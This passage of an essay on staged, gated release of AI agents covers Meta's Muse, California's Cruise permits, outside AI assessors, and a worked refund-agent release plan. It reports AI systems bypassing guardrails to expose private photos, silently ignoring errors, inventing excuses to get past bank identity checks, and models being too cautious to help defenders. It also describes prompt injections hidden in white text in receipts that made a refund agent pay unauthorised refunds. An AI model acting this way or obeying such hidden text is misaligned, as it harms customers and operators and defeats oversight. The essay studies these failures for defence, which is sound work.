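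Shah's words imply that a threshold existed, but the article doesn't report what it measured or Muse's result. Meta did describe one safeguard, a separate agent that checks planned actions and sometimes makes Muse ask for permission. The article also doesn't identify who made the decision. Shah defended it publicly, but he is responsible for AI products, so he would not meet the independence condition if the decision was his.

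Employees were still reporting faults in internal posts the week of the launch. In one case, Muse bypassed its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos after somebody asked it to identify toys in pictures from a child's party. Another employee asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, and found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without reporting them. Meta did not comment on these incidents.

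Muse may still have met its minimum bar despite these faults, because such a bar usually allows some errors. But exposing private photos is much more serious than missing a ticket, because nobody can undo the disclosure. If Meta had published a question such as "How often does Muse open files the user didn't authorise?", readers could judge whether the photo incident should have stopped the launch.

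The delay of several months is evidence that Meta could postpone a release, but the first public release was still broad. Anyone in the United States could get a basic version free, and Muse could already connect to email, payment, health and smart-home apps. Users choose which apps to connect and can withdraw access at any time. This limits the damage for careful users, but it means that people who haven't seen Meta's test results must decide how much exposure to accept.

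### California's permits for driverless cars

In California, state agencies outside the company decide whether a self-driving car can move to the next stage of release. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing the cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether a company may carry paying passengers. A DMV permit covers stated conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather, and a company needs the DMV's approval to go beyond them.

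The criteria are less strict than this structure suggests. To get a deployment permit, a company has to describe its testing and certify that it considers its vehicles safe, but the rules have not set a maximum crash rate. In 2025, the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars at each testing stage. By the 3/n rule, a car that drives 50,000 miles without an injury could still injure somebody about every 17,000 miles. The proposed minimum would keep out companies with very little experience, but meeting it wouldn't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

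Cruise, owned by General Motors, had all the permits it needed by August 2023, when the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that driverless cars were obstructing emergency crews. Within days of the approval, after several crashes, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public deployment with immediate effect. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV also said that Cruise had at first not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise disputed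 this.

The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company went back to the first stage. The suspension of its driverless permits had no end date, and Cruise would have had to satisfy the department to get them back. General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxi business in December 2024.

The DMV had two advantages over the gates at OpenAI and Meta. It earned nothing from Cruise's expansion, and Cruise could not legally overrule it. But it depended on Cruise for much of its evidence. In August it had asked Cruise to reduce its fleet, but it suspended the permits only after a woman had been badly hurt. An outside decision-maker therefore also needs direct access to logs and recordings, and penalties for a company that withholds them.

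### Official guidance and outside checks for AI

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises controlling a rollout by users, tools and systems, covers some of the six conditions. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people accountable, use technical controls, help users act responsibly and check that human oversight is effective. But the framework is voluntary, and it leaves the operator to decide what error rate is acceptable and whether the person accountable for the agent should be independent of its launch, so an operator could follow it carefully and still have a gate that never blocks wider access.

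OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine its evidence. In November it signed agreements with four organisations that study AI safety: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can see some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims, one of which is that models haven't tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its two reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

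Critics think the assessors' access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The assessors should improve the evidence and the public record, but the published terms provide for reports and don't mention a power to stop a release.

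California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November that would have the state set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These are proposals, so for now no California agency can block an AI agent as the DMV blocked Cruise.

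*Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the different ideas that Anthropic and OpenAI had sent the governor in October. Anthropic suggested letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if an independent assessment confirms a risk of catastrophic harm. A common state-run fund would pay the assessors, so they wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they examine. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises, for example by isolating an agent or withdrawing its tools.

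Anthropic's proposal creates an independent decision-maker. OpenAI's makes sure that a decision to stop can take effect, but largely leaves that decision with the company. A good outside gate would need both independence and a way to make its decision to stop take effect.

### Objections to staged release

Hamza Chaudhry warned that gradual rollouts expose the world to unsolved problems, and Nolan reported that he also called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Some of those exposed never agreed to take part. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer in the test that led to its break-in. An operator can justify testing small refunds under a low cap on the grounds that some failures appear only in real use. That does not justify risking leaked photos or an attack on another company's systems, and an operator should have to show that such effects are blocked before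 a stage begins.

The opposite complaint is that gates delay benefits, including uses that prevent harm. Forlini reports that when Hugging Face was fighting off the attack by OpenAI's models, it tried to use Anthropic's models for its defence, but they were too cautious to help, so it turned to an open Chinese model. OpenAI also expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. An operator that ignores these problems will refuse access too often. It can reduce them by giving trusted defenders earlier access, as OpenAI did. It can also set a deadline for answering the question without deciding the answer in advance. If the deadline passes with too little data, the operator has to explain why, and access does not widen.

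A company may also fear that its competitors won't wait. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it argued for common standards on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

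The idea built on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he wanted the limits to be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, so it can be used to set a limit that a model either meets or fails. But Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date, and companies would have to use the same test text for their figures to be comparable. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model has access to. Two agents that run on the same model have the same perplexity even if only one of them can make payments, so a perplexity limit couldn't replace gates for particular actions.

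On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security. Amodei also called for a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and a regulator could ban its release.

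Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research on improving later ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the wait as an experiment and mentions no finding that would lengthen it. Unless Anthropic has a rule for extending the wait, it is a pause, not a gate. The six-week delay is closer to a gate because an unsatisfactory answer would extend it, although Anthropic judges what is satisfactory.

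Common rules would reduce the advantage of companies that don't wait, but much depends on who enforces them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they intend to create it without government oversight. Such a body could agree on tests and thresholds sooner than a legislature, but it would be less convincing as a judge of its founders' launches. In the meantime, competition is a weak excuse for most operators. A shop whose rival already lets an agent issue refunds loses some staff time by waiting another month, and it can compare that loss with the cost of errors the agent might make.

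Finally, a gate before public release can come too late, because a model can do harm during internal use. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and the long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew had published its results while only employees were using it. A company that decides not to sell a model may still let its staff run it with access to code and private messages. OpenAI's review before internal deployment and Amodei's proposed law both address this problem, and Anthropic's proposal to California would let a court suspend internal use too. For the same reason, the shop's first gate has to come before the agent receives its login. If ten trained employees try out an agent that can read the live customer database and send emails, it can leak every customer's address before any customer has used it.

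## A worked release plan for an agent that issues refunds

In this invented example, a retailer receives 5,000 refund requests a week, all handled by employees. Of these, 3,000 are small (up to $50), 1,900 are medium ($50 to $500) and 100 are large (over $500). The retailer wants an agent to read each message, check the order and issue the refund. It expects the agent to pay about 2,100 small requests and 1,000 medium ones, and to pass the rest to employees.

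The agent may pay a refund or pass the request on, but it may not refuse one. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* explains that a retailer can breach Australian consumer law if its chatbot wrongly denies a shopper a remedy. A gate that counts only unauthorised refunds would miss these wrongful denials.

A refund counts as unauthorised if the retailer's policy doesn't allow it, if the amount is too high, or if the agent pays before checking that the order is eligible.

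### The plan

| Stage | Permitted effects | Named question | Sample and threshold | Largest possible loss | Decision-maker | What a yes permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | None | How often does the agent propose an unauthorised refund? | 181 random proposals, at most 4 unauthorised (rules out a rate of 5%) | No refunds | Head of customer service | The write test |
| 2. Write test | Refunds in a copy of the payment system | Does each refund go to the right order, once and within the limits? | 300 prepared cases, including 50 attacks, with no failures | No real money, if the copy is sealed off | Head of payments | Real refunds that an employee approves |
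| 3. Per-action approval with planted errors | Refunds up to $500 that an employee has accepted | Is the agent accurate enough to try without a reviewer, and do reviewers catch errors? | 456 random proposals, at most 4 unauthorised (rules out 2%); reviewers reject at least 54 of 60 planted errors | $40,000 a day, if reviewers accept every wrong refund | Head of accounts | A trial of small refunds without review |
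| 4. Small unattended refunds | Refunds up to $50, at most 40 a day and $2,000 a day | How often does the agent issue an unauthorised refund when nobody checks first? | 473 random refunds, all fully audited, at most 1 unauthorised (rules out 1%) | 473 × $50 = $23,650 | Head of accounts | All refunds up to $50 without review, up to $10,000 a day |
| 5. Larger unattended refunds | Refunds of $50 to $500, at most 20 a day and $10,000 a day | How often does the agent err when more money is at stake? | 947 random refunds, all fully audited, at most 1 unauthorised (rules out 0.5%) | 947 × $500 = $473,500 | Finance director | All refunds up to $500 without review, up to $30,000 a day |

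The sample sizes give 95% confidence, using the earlier method for clean and nearly clean records. The head of digital sales, who commissioned the agent, does not decide whether it passes any of the gates.

At the fourth stage, the agent decides which refunds to pay. Software then picks 40 of the small refunds at random each day and pays them without review, while employees review the others. The agent can't tell which refunds the software will pick, and an auditor reads all 40 the next day.

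The loss column covers refunds only, so the software also has to limit what the agent tells customers. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy. A promise can therefore cost the retailer money before the agent uses the payment system. In the unattended stages, the retailer's software sends a standard reply that gives only the refund amount.

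### From shadow mode to approval

In shadow mode, auditors find two unauthorised proposals in 181, so the agent passes. The retailer records both numbers because an error rate is hard to interpret without the number of cases. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system that decides sellers' appeals on a large e-commerce platform, and reports that none of the system's approvals in live use was wrong. That is encouraging, but even 100 approvals without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

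The auditors read each run from start to finish, because the final reply can look right even when the steps behind it were wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. In some, the agent paid the right refund without checking eligibility, and the customer received the same reply as in a correct run. An AI judge that saw only the request and the reply could not tell these runs from correct ones. When the same model checked every step, it caught all the faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. Mohammadi considers 100 clean runs too few to certify such a judge for production, so the retailer uses human auditors.

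For the write test, the retailer's payment processor provides an isolated copy of its system. Stripe's guide *Sandboxes* notes that card networks don't process payments made in such a copy, so the test costs no money but can't show how a bank will handle a refund. Some of the 300 cases resemble tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026). For example, two customer accounts look alike, or a customer claims in a comment that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund.

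The agent fails its first run of the 300 cases because it requests the same $20 refund twice when the payment system responds slowly. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that a business can issue several refunds against one payment as long as their total doesn't exceed the original charge, so on a $60 order both would have gone through. Engineers fix the fault and rerun all 300 cases without a failure. None of the 50 attacks that testers typed into the body of customers' messages works.

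The agent now gets access to the live payment system, where software holds each refund until an employee approves it. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* shows this setup with an agent that reads a customer's email and compares it with the refund policy. Code pauses the agent just before it creates the refund and waits for a person to type "y".

A second AI model would be cheaper than an employee, but it might share the agent's weaknesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's offices under an AI "CEO" that used the same model. The CEO approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

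The retailer's reviewers reject 55 of the 60 planted errors. The auditors score the agent's proposals before any correction and find one unauthorised refund in 456. The head of accounts approves the trial in which the agent issues refunds without review.

### The failed gate

On the sixth day of the trial, at case 210, the agent refunds $42 for a kettle bought too long ago to return. In the attached PDF receipt, the auditor finds a message to the agent, written in white text on a white background, that the returns team has approved an exception. The plan allows one failure, so the head of accounts lets the trial continue. Stopping would probably have been wiser, because a thief whose trick works has good reason to repeat it.

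On the ninth day, at case 340, the agent pays a $48 refund because of tiny text in the corner of an attached photo. This is its second unauthorised refund, and the rule allowed only one in 473 cases. The remaining 133 cases can't change the result, so the trial ends, and the software goes back to requiring approval for every refund the same day.

The retailer has lost $90. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes only a "very short window" for cancelling a refund, after which the business has to create a new charge to recover the money. The retailer writes off both sums.

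The head of digital sales objects that two errors in 340 cases is a rate of 0.6%, below the 1% limit. But an agent with a true error rate of 1% would make two or fewer errors in 340 cases about 34% of the time, and the results are compatible with rates up to 1.8%. The agent may still be below the limit, but the retailer had agreed to widen access only if it could rule out a rate of 1%.

He then suggests continuing to 628 cases, where two failures would have been acceptable. The retailer could have allowed for this in advance. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the US standards institute's handbook on statistics, describes double sampling plans, in which inspectors take a second sample only if the first doesn't lead them to accept or reject the lot. DoD's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), a table from the US Department of Defense, has inspectors check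 34 items from a lot of 401 to 10,000. They accept the lot if they find no defects and reject it if they find four. With one, two or three defects, they check another 34 and accept the lot if the total is three or fewer. Both limits are set before inspection starts. The retailer's plan had no second sample, and adding one after two failures would make it easier for a bad agent to pass.

### Why the remaining requests need a new sample

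Both attacks arrived in attachments, so reviewers must still approve requests with attachments until the retailer has a tested defence. Reviewers may miss white text, as the agent's testers did, but they can still catch an incorrect refund if their screen shows the purchase date and return deadline from the order record alongside the agent's summary.

Of the 340 audited refunds, 68 had attachments and 272 did not. None of the 272 was unauthorised. If an audit of another 27 without attachments also found none, the clean record would reach 299, enough to rule out a 1% error rate, but only by leaving out the 68 with attachments.

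But the team would be choosing which cases to drop based on where the errors occurred. If both errors had involved kettles, it could have dropped kettles. Suppose an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong in every product group, and a team audits 375 refunds in five equal groups. If the team chooses four groups in advance, their 300 refunds will all be correct about 5% of the time. If it waits for the results and can drop whichever group contains the errors, the remaining four will be error-free about 15% of the time. This triples the agent's chance of passing without making it any better at issuing refunds.

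Attachments are a more convincing group than kettles because the auditors know how the attacks worked, and that is a good reason to send requests with attachments back to approval. It is weaker evidence that the other requests are safe, because the 272 refunds date from a time when thieves had an easier route. Once the retailer closes that route, thieves can hide instructions in the message itself or on a linked page.

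The retailer therefore treats the clean record of the 272 as a hypothesis to test. It changes the software to send any message with an attachment or a link to an employee. People who didn't design this change write 50 new attacks to run on the copy of the payment system, and none succeeds. Auditors then score 473 new proposals, chosen at random from those for requests without attachments or links, while employees still approve every refund. The limit is again one unauthorised refund.

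This sample risks no money on unreviewed refunds, but it can't show how thieves will behave once refunds are paid without review. The retailer therefore has to keep the daily cap and continue auditing a random sample of refunds after it removes review.

### What a later yes would permit

Suppose the auditors find one unauthorised refund among the 473. The agent may then issue refunds of up to $50 without review, within the daily cap, if the request has no attachments or links. That covers about 1,680 refunds a week. At an error rate just under 1%, up to 17 of them would be wrong, which would cost about $500 at an average refund of $30.

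Refunds above $50 still need approval, because they attract different customers and more ambitious fraud. The retailer may now begin the fifth stage, but it could reasonably decide not to. Removing review from 1,000 larger refunds a week would save about 33 hours of work, worth about $1,000 at $30 an hour. If the average larger refund is $200, an error rate of 0.5% would cost as much. The agent would have to do much better than the threshold for the change to be worthwhile.

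A new model version goes back to shadow mode because the 473 results came from the old one. Changes outside the model can also alter the agent's decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) finds that when a model sees similar past requests before deciding a new one, its decision shifts towards their recorded outcomes. The retailer would therefore need new evidence if it added last Christmas's unusually generous refunds to the records the agent consults.

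Memory could have a similar effect. *MemEvoBench* (2026) covers the risk that an agent turns past small refunds into a general rule. In an example from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent whose memory shows that refunds nearly always satisfy customers issues one to somebody who never asked for it. To avoid this, the retailer clears the agent's memory after each request.

Access to account details needs its own question, because the audits counted wrong payments and the standard replies gave the agent no chance to disclose anything. An agent with a perfect record on payments could still reveal internal information. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of a refund agent that reasoned that it should not reveal a customer's internal flags, then mentioned internal concerns about the customer's past refunds in its reply.

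Customers' requests can change too. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation in which six AI assistants tried to recover a train fare after the deadline for claims. One sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, and another invented excuses to get around a bank's identity checks. Each assistant ran only once, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen. But if many customers begin to use such assistants, the retailer's sample will no longer resemble the requests it receives. The permission therefore expires after three months unless recent audits support it.

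### The same agent in a percentage rollout

Suppose the retailer had skipped the stages and given the agent full refund powers for 1% of customers in the first week and 10% in the second. The agent would have issued about 32 refunds the first week and 315 the second.

The retailer would learn some things sooner. The duplicate refunds might appear within days, and the retailer would see about ten refunds above $50 in the first week, whereas the staged plan reaches larger refunds only at the approval stage. The retailer would also learn immediately how real banks respond.

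The hidden instructions would probably take longer to discover. If attacks succeeded as often as in the trial, the chance of at least one success would be about 17% in the 1% week and 84% in the 10% week. Even then, somebody would have to notice, and the payment system would record the refund as successful while the thief would have no reason to complain. If the retailer relied on error rates and complaints, it could go to full release and pay about 19 such refunds a week until the accountants checked the books.

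The retailer could solve this by auditing every refund in the rollout. Collecting 473 refunds would take 15 weeks with 1% of customers, but only 11 days with 10%, about as long as the fourth stage takes. The rollout's main disadvantage is the larger possible loss, because the same trick that earned a thief $48 in the trial could earn $1,200 on a laptop.

A faulty or manipulated agent might also refund orders that nobody had asked about. Stripe allows refunds only to the original payment method, so a thief can't redirect other people's refunds to a new card, but the retailer still loses the money. Refunds come out of the retailer's available balance, and card refunds stay pending if it runs out. If the retailer keeps a balance of $400,000, the agent could pay out all of it in the 1% week. By comparison, the most the retailer could lose in the whole fourth stage was $23,650.

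### Costs, delay and judgements

Writing or auditing a case takes about 15 minutes. Before the second decision on small refunds, the retailer spends about 450 hours on the audits, the prepared cases and the planted errors, which costs about $13,600 at $30 an hour. That total excludes engineers' time and the new attacks.

The plan takes nine weeks: one for shadow mode, two each for the write test and approval, and four for the failed trial, the repair and the new sample. Without the failure, it would have taken a little under seven. The extra 16 days cost about $4,800 in reviews the retailer had hoped to end.

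Releasing an agent faster may not save time, because the company might have to roll it back. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of companies in a survey had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. Sinch, which sells customer-communication services, commissioned the survey, so the figure deserves some caution.

The retailer also gets most of the benefit before the fourth stage. If an employee needs six minutes to handle a refund by hand and two to check the agent's proposal, having employees approve the agent's proposals saves about 207 hours a week. Ending review for small refunds without attachments saves another 56. The retailer can wait for those 56 hours, provided two minutes is long enough for a careful check, which the planted errors help it test.

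The retailer can measure how many requests it receives and how long a review takes. The sample sizes and maximum losses are calculated from the thresholds and caps. But the thresholds and caps are judgements, as are the 95% confidence level, the number of attacks, the required catch rate and the three-month expiry. The head of accounts chose 1% because she could accept about 20 wrong small refunds a week. If she had been willing to accept twice as many, the rule would have allowed one unauthorised refund in 236 cases, and the agent would have passed, because it made its first error at case 210 and its second at case 340.
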